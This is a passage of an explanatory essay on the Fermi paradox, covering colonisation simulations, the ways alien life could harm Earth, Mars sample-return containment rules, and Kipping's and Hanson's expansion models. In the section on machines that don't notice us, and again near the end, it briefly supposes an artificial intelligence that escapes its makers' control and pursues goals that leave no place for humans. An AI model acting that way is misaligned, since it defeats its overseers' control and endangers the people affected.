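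Landis's model treats the stars as fixed, but real stars drift past each other at about 30 kilometres per second. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated 10,000 moving systems, in which each settled system sent a ship to whichever unsettled system it could reach soonest. A settlement with no target in range could wait for one to drift closer, so an expansion that stopped for lack of nearby targets would resume before long on the timescale of the galaxy. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second and carry their settlements with them, so stellar motion alone would spread settlement across the galaxy in 300 million years at most, even if the ships were slow and had a short range.

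Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues then allowed settlements to die out. Let T_s be the average lifetime of a settlement, and T_l the average time it needs to launch a ship to another system. If new settlements balance lost ones, the fraction of suitable systems that are settled at any moment is:

X = 1 − T_l / T_s

If settlements last a million years and launch a ship every 100,000 years, 90 per cent of suitable systems are settled. If they launch one every 900,000 years, only 10 per cent are settled, and if launches are more than a million years apart, settlements should die out.

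In one run of the simulations, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average but needed 210,000 to launch a ship, so the formula predicted that none would remain. But clusters of a few dozen systems persisted because they happened to be close enough to resettle each other whenever a settlement died out. Large unsettled regions surrounded these clusters, and a typical system in this run had about an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without being settled. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), which simulates competing civilisations, also found that even the dominant ones left large gaps where small civilisations survived.

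These results show that a galaxy can contain interstellar settlers who have not come here recently. But a million years is a small part of Earth's history, and Earth is less likely to go unvisited over longer periods. The gaps also depend partly on a shortage of planets that suit the settlers. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call this the Aurora effect, after a novel in which colonists find that a seemingly habitable world is unusable. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* points out that the shortage would matter much less to machines, which could use almost any system with enough raw material.

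### Cost and motive

Perhaps civilisations could cross the galaxy but have no good reason to. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe Stephen Ashworth's 2012 design for a 10-million-tonne ship that would carry 10,000 people at 5 per cent of the speed of light. He estimated that it would need about 6.9 × 10²⁴ joules of energy. An economy of 900 billion people spread across a solar system would need about six years to produce that much, and humanity today would need more than 10,000 years. The people who paid for the ship would never see it arrive. Trade with the settlement would be almost impossible, and replies to messages could take decades. A civilisation might try this a few times and give up, especially if the first settlements failed.

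A small probe would cost much less, and if it could replicate, a civilisation would need to build only one. Ellery also gives several reasons to launch one: a civilisation might want to learn about the galaxy or watch for threats, and if it survives long enough, it will have to leave its home star before the star dies. The last reason applies to every long-lived civilisation, but moving to one new star every few billion years would involve little expansion.

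Cost and lack of interest are good reasons to think that q, the chance that a civilisation becomes expansive, is low, but we can't tell how low. If q is one in 1,000 and the galaxy has had only ten civilisations, it is very unlikely that any became expansive. If the galaxy has had ten billion, as in the generous example above, the same q gives ten million expansive civilisations.

### How far distance protects us

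Distance gives good protection against a civilisation that might react to us. Humans have been sending radio signals for a little over a century. If a civilisation detected the earliest of them and immediately sent a ship at a tenth of light speed, the ship's journey would take ten times as long as the signal's. The ship could arrive within the next 100 years only if it came from within about 20 light-years. About 130 stars are that close. If one star in a billion has a civilisation, the chance that there is one among them is about one in eight million. A ship sent at the same speed from 4,400 light-years away would arrive roughly 48,000 years after the first signals left Earth.

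That calculation doesn't apply to anyone who set out earlier. Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, so distant astronomers could have identified it as a planet with life long before there were people here. A settlement frontier could also arrive without anyone having noticed Earth. Distance would only delay an expansive civilisation, by a million years or two in Hart's version and by up to 300 million years with the slowest ships in the moving-star model. If such a civilisation had appeared on the far side of the galaxy a billion years ago, it would have had time to reach us even at the slowest of these speeds. We would then be safe from it only if it had died out, stopped or passed us by.

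## How could life from elsewhere harm us?

Life from elsewhere could harm us in several ways, and distance is a good defence against some of them and almost none against others. A civilisation might attack us on purpose, its machines might use up the Solar System without noticing us, it might send a message that does damage, or alien microbes, in Martian dust for example, might get loose on Earth. Only this last danger involves the microbes themselves. People who argue from cosmic scale and isolation seldom say which danger they mean.

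Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, sorted the imaginable outcomes of contact with a civilisation into beneficial, neutral and harmful. The benefits range from learning that we are not alone to getting help with hunger and disease. A neutral civilisation might hide from us, or broadcast only its equivalent of old television. The list of harms is long, but Baum and colleagues warn that this doesn't make harm likely, and they give no probabilities. They are more confident that the other civilisation would win a fight. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so any civilisation we meet has probably had technology for much longer, and one that could reach Earth would have mastered interstellar travel, which we have not.

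### Deliberate attack

In April 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in a television documentary that contact with aliens could be too risky. Like the reply, he started from the size of the universe, saying that "the numbers alone" made it rational to think about aliens (quoted in Varsity's *Alien attack on earth is possible, says Stephen Hawking*). According to the Associated Press (2010), he expected most of them to resemble microbes or small animals. But he thought advanced ones might become nomads, conquering whatever planets they could reach and using each one as material for more spaceships. He compared a visit from them to Columbus's arrival in America, and The Christian Science Monitor's *If aliens call, should we answer?* reported that he was still making the comparison in 2016.

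Hawking agreed that planets are numerous and that most life is simple, but he was still afraid. The number of planets gave him reason to expect microbes, but to expect conquerors he also had to assume that some civilisations become expansive. His evidence was human behaviour. "We only have to look at ourselves", he said, according to Heussner (2010), in *Stephen Hawking*. Human history shows that an intelligent species can behave this way, but it doesn't show how often others do.

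The Columbus comparison is also a weak argument against sending messages. Columbus crossed the Atlantic in about five weeks and was looking for Asia. Nobody in America had invited him, so silence would not have prevented his arrival.

Baum and colleagues doubt that aliens would attack us for food or slaves, since a civilisation able to cross interstellar space should already have met those needs with machines. Other motives are harder to rule out, such as spreading a religion or remaining the only power in the galaxy. Aliens might even want us for entertainment. Carl Sagan recalled the biologist J. B. S. Haldane pointing out that people keep sea lions partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses, and humans might have some equally unsuspected talent.

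Unselfish aliens could be dangerous too. Baum and colleagues imagine a civilisation that values all civilisations equally, sees humanity expanding destructively, and strikes early to protect the others. They advise us to avoid appearing expansive, and note that distant astronomers could detect the greenhouse gases we have added to the air. But astronomers 4,400 light-years away would now see Earth as it was in the Bronze Age. Only civilisations within two or three hundred light-years could have seen any effect of industry.

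The philosopher Carlos Mariscal (2017) replies directly to Hawking in *Universal Biology Does Not Prescribe Planetary Isolationism*, arguing that it would be irrational to make an enormous effort to fight strangers just because one had become aware of them. He writes that when Canadians posted friendly videos about Americans during the 2016 election, nobody travelled to Halifax to hug or punch them. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a message would provoke an attack, but a weaker answer to the fear of nomads who were coming anyway.

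Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argues that hostility is a losing strategy, because conflicts escalate until both sides lose and peaceful civilisations would unite against an aggressor. These risks may deter civilisations from attacking each other, but humanity can't strike back across interstellar space and has no known allies. Borisenko allows for rare exceptions, including young civilisations that attack first out of fear. He also thinks friendly civilisations probably exist within 100 light-years, so on his view our safety would depend on their good behaviour rather than on distance.

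### Would aliens compete with us for resources?

Mariscal argues that aliens would have little reason to compete with us even if they could get here easily. Populations on Earth compete because they need the same things. A rabbit brought to Australia eats plants that might have fed a wallaby. But a rabbit doesn't compete with a methanogen, a microbe that gets its energy by making methane, because they live on different food. Mariscal thinks creatures from another world would probably not compete with us either. Life on Earth uses only a small fraction of the possible biological molecules, and generally only one of their two mirror-image forms, so aliens would be unlikely to use our bodies as food.

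This argument is fairly convincing for animals. A predator with enzymes made for right-handed amino acids would get little nourishment from a human, but it might still bite one before learning that.

The argument also works for microbes that feed on other organisms, but less well for those that make their own food. Sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and phosphate are the same for all organisms and have no left- or right-handed forms. Mariscal himself points out that life on Earth is built from six of the most common elements in the universe. An alien alga could need the same light and phosphate as ours, and it would have an advantage if the animals that graze on algae couldn't digest it. Organisms can also do harm without competing for food, as when the first bacteria to release oxygen poisoned many of the organisms around them.

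Mariscal's argument is weakest for civilisations, because they use matter and energy for much more than food. Aliens that couldn't digest us could still want iron, silicon or sunlight, and Hawking's nomads wanted planets as building material. Borisenko replies that carrying materials between stars would cost far more than they were worth. That is a good reason not to expect aliens to ship ore home, but settlers or machines could use the material where they found it.

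### Machines that don't notice us

Humans have wiped out many species without meaning to, and sometimes without knowing they existed. Baum and colleagues suggest that aliens could do the same to us. One of their examples is a wave of self-replicating probes that spreads through the galaxy because of a design fault. Another is an artificial intelligence that escapes its makers' control and pursues a goal that leaves no place for humans. The makers might be kind, or might have died out long ago. Mariscal's point about the effort of fighting strangers doesn't address this danger, since the machines could destroy us without intending to fight.

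The visitors might not be intelligent. In *Bad Aliens, Meme Armor, and Intelligence in the Universe*, a pair of 2010 Scientific American blog posts, the blogger imagines organisms no smarter than jellyfish that drift between worlds by instinct and settle on useful ones, perhaps like locusts. The idea is partly a joke, and the blogger admits it is hard to see how such creatures would escape their home planet's gravity.

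Whether indifferent machines would harm us depends on how much material and energy they collected. A probe that built a few copies of itself and moved on could get everything it needed from one asteroid. But the main asteroid belt has only about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass, so machines built to gather as much material as possible would eventually start taking it from the planets. They could also kill us without touching Earth, by blocking its sunlight. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and machines that collected most of the rest could easily block our share too.

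Distance would only delay machines like these. Baum and colleagues think exponentially growing civilisations are unlikely to exist, since we would probably have noticed them. However, they allow for a civilisation that expands as fast as it can sustain, and they expect it would use up Earth's resources and destroy us if we got in its way.

### Messages

A message travels at the speed of light and needs no ship. A signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so one sent from 4,400 light-years away would arrive about 48,000 times fainter than the same signal sent from 20 light-years away. A sender could make up for this with a more powerful transmitter or a narrower beam. Distance therefore protects us less from messages than from anything else a civilisation might send.

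Baum and colleagues mention two ways a hostile sender could harm us with a message. The sender might include something like a computer virus, or might persuade people to build a device that turned out to be destructive.

A computer virus sent by radio is implausible unless people help it. The software on a radio telescope stores a signal as a list of numbers and doesn't run it as a program. To break in, the sender would have to exploit a flaw in that software, and a sender 1,000 light-years away would have had to design the attack about 1,000 years before the software was written. But a sender could use arithmetic to teach us a programming language and then include a program, which somebody might decide to run. Plans for a device would also be harmless until somebody followed them.

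We could therefore protect ourselves by not running or building anything from a message until we understood it, but everyone would have to agree. A radio signal from space reaches half the Earth at once, so anyone with a large enough telescope could record it, and a single reckless group might cause a disaster.

A friendly message might be more dangerous than a hostile one, because people would have good reason to use what they learned from it. The Scientific American posts compare this to showing a medieval baron how to make a nuclear weapon. Baum and colleagues suggest that aliens might describe their biology to help us guard against their diseases, and that someone here might use the information to create such a disease. The aliens wouldn't need to trick us or know anything about our computers to cause this kind of harm, but we would have to understand their message, and Baum and colleagues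 think we might not.

Contact might also demoralise us. Baum and colleagues note that contact with modern societies has usually led to the demise of Stone Age ones. But those societies generally also faced new diseases, violence and the loss of their land, which a radio signal would not bring. If we merely detected a civilisation, Baum and colleagues think the effect might be like that of the Copernican revolution, which changed how people thought but did not radically alter politics. Mariscal expects a message to do no more damage than a YouTube comment section or malicious hackers, but hackers can do a great deal of damage.

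### Microbes that reach Earth

Microbes on a planet around another star are almost no danger to us, because they would have to cross light-years of space inside a rock. Microbes on Mars or an icy moon could reach us more easily, since a spacecraft could bring them here and meteorites from Mars already land on Earth. But the most likely find on Mars is a fossil billions of years old, which couldn't infect anybody.

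Living cells from another world probably couldn't infect us either. A virus gets into a cell by attaching to particular molecules on its surface, and relies on the cell's machinery to read its genes. A virus from a separate origin of life would be unlikely to fit our molecules, and our cells probably couldn't read its genes. A bacterium has to find food in the body and survive the immune system, and most bacteria on Earth can't do this even though they share our basic chemistry. Baum and colleagues note that alien diseases would have evolved without us, so we might be useless to them as hosts. They add that if one did infect us, it could be devastating because nobody would have any immunity.

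Some microbes infect people without having adapted to them. The bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease normally lives inside amoebae, but it can infect human lungs because some of our immune cells are similar to amoebae, and they are similar because humans and amoebae are related. Martian microbes that shared an ancestor with life on Earth would therefore be more likely to infect us than microbes with an independent origin.

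An alien microbe could also damage an ecosystem without infecting anything, like the alga that nothing can eat. Immune systems might not even notice it, because they recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules. Biologists have the same worry about bacteria that someone might one day build from mirror-image molecules. Baum and colleagues compare the danger to that of an invasive species, but also think an alien organism might live in a way that nothing here does and cause no harm. Most Martian microbes would probably die on Earth, because they would be used to cold, dry conditions and would meet competitors that have had billions of years to adapt to this planet. Caution is still warranted because there might be no way to get rid of one that survived and spread.

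According to *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?*, any microbes on Mars would have been reaching Earth in meteorites for billions of years. This is somewhat reassuring, but a trip by spacecraft is much less harsh. Most rocks from Mars spend hundreds of thousands or millions of years in space, exposed to radiation, while a spacecraft takes months and protects its cargo. Also, nearly all the Martian meteorites found so far are igneous rock, whereas Perseverance has collected mudstone. The paper still supports keeping the rules for returned samples, and argues that searching for life on Mars first would make it safer to bring anything back.

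### The rules for returned samples

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. COSPAR, an international committee on space research, publishes a policy to help them comply. The current version, COSPAR (2026), is voluntary and not legally binding. Samples from the Moon and Venus can return without special precautions, but for Mars the policy calls for a "restricted Earth return", with these conditions:

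- The returning spacecraft must not crash in a way that could break it open.
- Unsterilised samples, and any unsterilised equipment that has touched Mars, must stay sealed in containment.
- Scientists must test the unsterilised samples promptly, under strict containment and with the most sensitive methods available.
- If they find anything from beyond Earth that can replicate, the sample must remain in containment unless they sterilise it.

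The 2026 version of the policy also gives guidance on samples from icy worlds, which earlier versions lacked even for Europa and Enceladus. Contamination would be harder to control with astronauts on Mars than with rocks. COSPAR gives the protection of Earth the highest priority on crewed Mars missions, but accepts that people working on the surface can't do everything inside closed systems.

A test that finds no life doesn't prove that a sample is safe. If one gram in every hundred contained living cells and a laboratory tested ten grams chosen at random, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing them. NASA and the European Space Agency therefore asked a team to work out when samples might be safe to release. *Mars Sample Return Campaign* (Cowing, 2026) describes the three-step protocol the team proposed, which includes checks for microbes and for whether they are alive or recently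 were. Scientists could also mistake a bacterium carried from Earth for Martian life and keep the samples locked away, which is one reason to clean the spacecraft thoroughly before launch.

NASA and COSPAR are both revising their planetary protection rules, but the main changes concern microbes that we might carry to other worlds. In a September 2026 order, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, set a limit of one in 10,000 per mission on the chance of contaminating another world with Earth life, and asked for recommendations on NASA's wider rules by December (reproduced in Cowing, 2026, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*). That same week, COSPAR's panel endorsed a similar limit as an option for Mars missions, though the change still needed final approval (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*).

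### Who will bring back the first samples?

The first samples from Mars will probably arrive in China. The Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch in 2028 and return about 500 grams of material in 2031. It entered the prototype stage this year, and its first scientific aim is to look for traces of life, according to a September report, *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces* (Deng, 2026). China plans a laboratory in Hefei where scientists will open and sterilise the samples and assess the biological risk. A Chinese official says the country will follow COSPAR's policy, according to *China Moves Forward on Mars Sample Return Mission* (David, 2026).

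Japan has launched a mission to collect material from Mars's largest moon, as Live Science's *World's first round-trip mission to Mars has launched* reported in October. Those samples won't need the same containment, because scientists consider the Martian moons lifeless, according to the COSPAR (2025) panel report.

The United States has the most promising samples but no mission to bring them back from Mars. David notes that an earlier review estimated the samples could be returned by 2035 for about $8 billion. For 2026, Congress provided $110 million for future Mars missions, according to *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, but none of it specifically for returning the samples.

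## What does the absence of visible aliens show?

Distance only delays an expansive civilisation, so the reassurance has to come from the absence of visible aliens. If one had arisen in the Milky Way more than a few hundred million years ago, it would probably have reached the Solar System by now, but nobody has found any trace of one here. So probably none has ever arisen in our galaxy, or at least not early enough to have reached us.

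If m is the expected number of expansive civilisations that have had time to reach us, the chance that none has arrived is e^(−m). That is about 0.005 per cent if m is 10, 5 per cent if m is 3, and 90 per cent if m is 0.1. The absence of visible aliens is therefore strong evidence that m is not as high as 10, but we can't use it to tell whether m is 0.1 or one in a billion.

Hart and Tipler went further and concluded that no other technological species has ever arisen in the galaxy. That follows only if q is high, because a galaxy full of civilisations that stay at home would look the same from here as an empty one. Someone worried about invaders doesn't need this stronger conclusion to be reassured.

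### One exception is enough

A single expansive civilisation could multiply and fill the galaxy, so a reluctance to travel explains the absence of visible aliens only if every civilisation has stayed at home. Suppose the galaxy has produced K civilisations, each with an independent chance q of becoming expansive. The chance that none of them did is (1 − q)^K. If q is 1 per cent, this is about 90 per cent for ten civilisations but only 0.004 per cent for a thousand. Reluctance can explain the absence if civilisations are few, but their small number would then explain most of it anyway.

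The formula assumes that civilisations decide independently. If they all had the same good reason to stay at home, K would no longer matter. Sergey Popov suggested such a reason in 2026. He thinks civilisations will become too complex for their members to manage and will hand their largest decisions to artificial intelligence, which would see no point in expanding for prestige or romance.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, replies that a rational civilisation would still want backups. Let p be the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V the value it puts on its own survival, and c the cost of sending copies of its knowledge elsewhere. Sending them is rational if:

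p × V > c

This could take very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a square kilometre of solar panels in space near Earth would receive in nine hours. A civilisation would therefore reject the idea only if it faced almost no risk or cared very little about surviving.

This is a good argument for sending some probes, but a weaker one for filling a galaxy. A hundred well-separated backups would protect a civilisation against nearly any disaster, and another million would add very little. Still, Ivliev needs only one civilisation that wants more than that, or one whose probes keep spreading when they should stop.

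### How little it takes to fill the universe

The same reasoning applies between galaxies. Tipler suggested in 1980 that self-replicating probes should have filled most of the universe by now, but he never calculated the effect of cosmic expansion, which carries galaxies apart while the probes travel. The astronomer David Kipping calculates this effect in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*.

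His model has three parameters. The spawn rate is how often a galaxy starts a wave of expansion, the speed is how fast the wave travels, and the start time is the earliest date at which a wave could begin. Once a wave reaches a galaxy, it takes over for good. The share of galaxies taken over by today is:

share filled = 1 − e^(−X)

X is the expected number of waves that would have reached a typical galaxy by now, including those that started there. The expected number that started in the galaxy itself is the spawn rate multiplied by the time available. Kipping counts the waves from elsewhere by taking each moment in the past, finding how many galaxies were close enough for a wave starting then to have arrived by today, multiplying that number by the spawn rate, and adding up the results.

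To estimate when waves could begin, Kipping assumes that technology takes about 4.5 billion years to appear, as it did on Earth. If rocky planets could form almost immediately after the Big Bang, waves could begin 4.5 billion years after it. For a more cautious estimate, he uses the star Kepler-444, which is about 11 billion years old and has five small planets, as proof that rocky planets existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. Waves could then begin 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang.

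| Speed of the wave | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Waves needed to fill half the universe by today |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | One per 240,000 galaxies |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | One per million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | One per billion galaxies |

Speed matters so much because the volume a wave can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so waves that travel ten times as fast can be a thousand times rarer. Suppose that a typical galaxy has 30 million microbial worlds, as in the earlier illustration. One slow wave per million galaxies would then mean that only one microbial world in 30 trillion had ever produced such a wave.

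The universe also goes abruptly from nearly empty to nearly full as slow waves become more common. With the earlier start, the formula makes it about 7 per cent full if one galaxy in ten million has started a slow wave, and 99.9 per cent full if one in 100,000 has. If we take our untouched surroundings at face value, slow waves can't be much more common than one per 230,000 galaxies, because above that rate a typical galaxy would have less than a 5 per cent chance of having escaped them. This limit would make it very unlikely that our own galaxy has produced an expansive civilisation.

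Kipping sees the result as a fine-tuning problem. For people to exist, waves must start at a rate of only about 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years, and he finds such a low rate puzzling. He compares it to the cosmological constant, which governs how empty space affects the expansion of the universe and is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than a simple quantum calculation suggests. Some physicists explain the constant's small value by supposing that it varies across many universes and that observers can exist only where it is small.

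The comparison with the cosmological constant is weak, and Kipping partly accepts this when he points out that the spawn rate isn't a fundamental constant. The cosmological constant puzzles physicists because their theories predict a much larger value, but no theory predicts that waves are common. A wave requires life, intelligence, technology and a decision to expand without limit, and the product of several small chances can easily be tiny. Totani's most pessimistic value for r, about 10⁻³⁸, would be enough by itself to make the product tiny.

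The model also covers only waves that never stop, slow down or die out. Kipping deliberately kept it simple, because each extra assumption gives critics another reason to reject the calculation. His limit therefore applies to machines that keep spreading, but not to settlers who stop after a few hundred stars.

### Why survivors always see an empty sky

In Kipping's model, regions that a wave has taken over no longer produce observers like us. Even if waves had filled 99.9 per cent of the universe, everyone who evolved on a planet of their own would find that no wave had reached it. Villagers on the slopes of a volcano likewise can't infer that eruptions are rare from the fact that lava has never reached their village, because the village wouldn't exist if it had.

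How much this selection effect weakens the argument depends on how we should reason from our own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should treat ourselves as a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. People like us should then expect to find themselves in an untouched region whether the universe is 0.1 per cent full or 99.9 per cent full. Our untouched surroundings are therefore no evidence of how full it is, and we can't use them to derive the limit of one wave per 230,000 galaxies.

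The self-indication assumption gives more weight to universes with more observers. Kipping supposes that whatever produces waves also produces observers, so the number of observers is proportional to the spawn rate times the share of the universe still empty. It peaks when the universe is about 63 per cent full. By this formula, a universe that is 99.9 per cent full gets about seven times the weight of one that is 0.1 per cent full, because it produces many more civilisations before it fills up.

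The silence is slightly bad news on that view. Kipping argues that if the self-indication assumption is right, we should expect a crowded universe, and since we don't see one, something must be removing observers or preventing them from arising. Waves of machines would do this, though he notes that other things might too. But Brewer and colleagues reject this kind of reasoning because it made Alice, in her jail cell, almost certain that life is common.

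Kipping and Lewis raise a different difficulty in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024). If civilisations fill most of the universe and we live in one of the gaps, our region isn't typical. This conflicts with cosmologists' usual assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. They add that astronomers could test the idea by looking for civilisations in very distant regions instead of nearby ones.

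Even in a nearly full universe, a wave would be unlikely to arrive soon. Kipping doesn't calculate this risk, but it can be estimated from his approximate formulas. If slow waves had filled 99.9 per cent of the universe, they would reach any remaining gap at a rate of roughly one to three per billion years. The chance of one arriving in the next century would be between one and three in ten million.

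The date we appeared also limits how high the risk can be, even though the selection effect hides how many waves there have been. The Sun formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, and people took another 4.5 billion years to appear. If waves reached a typical region every ten million years, hardly any region would last long enough for a planet that formed so late to produce observers, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. The best-known model of expanding aliens starts from the date we appeared.

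### The grabby aliens model

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans appeared surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If intelligence requires several hard steps, the chance of completing them rises steeply with the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to complete them. Nearly all civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, on planets of small, long-lived stars. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) calculate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

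They explain our early appearance by a deadline. Some civilisations become "grabby", which means they expand in all directions at the same constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, never die out unless another grabby civilisation displaces them, and prevent civilisations like ours from arising in their territory. Once they have taken all the space, no new civilisations can appear, so a civilisation like ours has to appear before then.

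The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from evidence we already have:

- **How steeply the birth rate rises with time.** They take this from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, with a middle estimate of six and a plausible range of 3 to 12.
- **How often grabby civilisations start.** They assume that today's date is typical of the dates on which such civilisations begin. This doesn't require humanity to become one, only that it could.
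- **How fast they expand.** They infer this from the fact that we don't see any.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity also expanded, the two frontiers would probably meet in 200 million to 2 billion years. If we stayed at home, the aliens would take at least about twice as long to reach us. An early meeting is improbable. The paper gives detailed figures for two scenarios, with a 1 per cent chance that the frontiers meet within 19 million years in one and within 6 million years in the other.

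The model also implies that other civilisations in our galaxy are unlikely, including harmless ones. We should expect even one other to have ever existed here only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. This supports the reply's claim that our neighbours are few and far away, but not the idea that distance will keep us safe forever.

### Why we might not see them coming

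Hanson and colleagues use another selection effect to explain why astronomers might see no grabby civilisations even if they controlled nearly half the universe. Suppose a civilisation expands at a fraction v of light speed. Its light has had time to reach us from anywhere within a certain distance, but its ships only from within v times that distance. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so if we ignore cases where one civilisation blocks another, a share v³ of the civilisations we could otherwise have seen would already be here, and we would never have evolved to look for them.

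| Speed, as a share of light speed | Share of "visible" civilisations that would already be here | Warning from one that starts 100 million light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 per cent | 900 million years |
| 0.5 | 12.5 per cent | 100 million years |
| 0.9 | 73 per cent | 11 million years |
| 0.99 | 97 per cent | 1 million years |

The absence of visible aliens would be very surprising if slow expansion were common, but it is hardly surprising if civilisations expand very fast. Hanson and colleagues find that expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly, and they conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

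For slow civilisations that visibly change their galaxies, the absence of visible aliens is a much better test than the absence of visitors. If they expand at a tenth of light speed, we should see 999 in the distance for every one that has arrived, and seeing them wouldn't have prevented us from existing. Ivliev describes one such search, the G-HAT survey, which used infrared data from the WISE space telescope to look for galaxies where a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. It found no obvious cases. Machines that collect as much energy as they can would produce a lot of waste heat, so this result is good evidence against the most destructive kind of slow expansion.

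Fast expansion is different because we would see it only shortly before it arrived. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *grabby aliens* lists as further reading a 2021 post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *Once we can see them, it's too late*. If a wave of expansion travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, we would have a million years' warning if it started 100 million light-years away, but only 44 years if it started 4,400 light-years away.

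Even if the model is right, aliens are very unlikely to arrive within the next few generations. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which the median wait before anyone on Earth could see a grabby civilisation is about 1.5 billion years, and the chance that light from one arrives in the next hundred years is one in 20 million.

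### Why aren't we grabby aliens ourselves?

The grabby model relies on the hard-steps model, which Mills and colleagues dispute. It also treats people as typical observers. But if grabby civilisations fill the universe, most observers should belong to them, as Barta (2023) points out in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*. Hanson thinks we need to explain why we don't live in the distant future around a red dwarf, where most observers would otherwise be. The grabby model explains this, but by the same reasoning we then need to explain why we aren't grabby aliens.

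In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, the cosmologist Ken Olum considers a civilisation that settles a billion planets with ten billion people each. It would have 10¹⁹ members, a billion times as many as ours. Even if only one civilisation in ten gets that large, only one observer in 100 million belongs to a smaller one.

One reply is to compare ourselves only with observers who evolved on their own planet. Barta objects that this is arbitrary, because if we can exclude grabby aliens on the grounds that we know we aren't grabby, we can also exclude observers on red-dwarf planets on the grounds that we know we don't live on one, which would leave nothing to explain in the first place.

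Brewer and colleagues offer a way to settle this. They argue that the choice of comparison group doesn't affect the conclusion as long as the group is large enough for the question. A group made up only of planet-born observers is large enough for asking when planet-born observers appear, but not for asking whether the universe is full of grabby ones. For that, we need the share of all observers who are both planet-born and as early as we are, which is:

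share who are planet-born × share of planet-born observers who are this early

Suppose that only 1 per cent of observers would appear as early as we did in a universe without grabby aliens, and that half of planet-born observers would in a universe with them. Our early date then favours grabby aliens by 50 to 1. But if only one observer in 100 million is planet-born in a universe with grabby aliens, as in Olum's example, then only one in 200 million would be both planet-born and this early, and the evidence favours a universe *without* grabby aliens by two million to one. Barta's objection is therefore serious if grabby civilisations have large populations.

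Counting civilisations instead of individuals doesn't help. Olum imagines an experiment in which half the groups have 10 people and half have 1,000. If you take part, you should expect to be in a large group, and discussing it with the rest of your group doesn't change that. Brewer and colleagues also count individuals.

A better reply is that the expanding systems may be unconscious machines, in which case nobody could find themselves being one. Barta thinks it odd that a civilisation would spread so far and leave its territory unpopulated. But machines that spread because of a design fault, or pursue a goal their makers didn't intend, would have no reason to populate anything, and they would be just as dangerous. Olum has a stronger answer, which is that even if nearly all expansion is unconscious, one populated civilisation in a billion would contain enough observers to bring the problem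 back. It is hard to believe there would be no such exceptions, for the same reason that it is hard to believe every civilisation stays at home.

The self-indication assumption avoids the problem because it favors universes with more observers by exactly the factor that Barta's argument counts against them. Center on Long-Term Risk finds that, given the same evidence, someone who accepts this assumption should be highly confident that there are many grabby civilisations, while someone who uses the self-sampling assumption and counts everyone in intelligent civilisations should lean towards humanity being alone.

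Olum thought that several causes might combine to keep large civilisations rare. If one civilisation in ten survives nuclear war, one in ten of those survives its next dangerous technology, and so on through nine obstacles, only one in a billion becomes large. According to the summary in *Annotated bibliography* (2023), Milan Ćirković replied in *Too Early?* that the universe becomes more hospitable to life as it ages, so it is too early for the absence of other civilisations to be a paradox.

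### Quiet civilisations

The argument so far assumes that we would notice an expansive civilisation. In 1973, John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, which holds that aliens know about us and deliberately leave us alone, as if Earth were a nature reserve. Sagan and Newman similarly suggested that travellers bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here.

The usual objection is that every civilisation in the galaxy would have to obey the same rule. A message takes up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so it is hard to see how they could agree on a rule or enforce it, and a single civilisation could defeat it by breaking it. The objection is much weaker if one civilisation got here first and kept others out. Vinding describes such a case, in which the first civilisation in a region quietly studies those that appear later. Only one civilisation would be observing and many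 would be observed, so we should expect to be among the observed.

He thinks information is the most plausible motive. A civilisation that expects to meet powerful strangers one day would want to know how intelligent species develop, and there may be very few examples within reach. Interfering would spoil the evidence, so it would also have a reason to stay out of sight.

Vinding then estimates how likely it is that advanced aliens are already near Earth. He gives a 10 per cent chance that some civilisation could have reached us by now, and a 10 per cent chance that it would be here if it could, which makes a prior of 1 per cent. If aliens were here, he gives a 10 per cent chance that they would leave no trace. He also gives a 98 per cent chance that we would see nothing truly unusual if they weren't here. If we have seen no trace, the posterior is:

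(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.001

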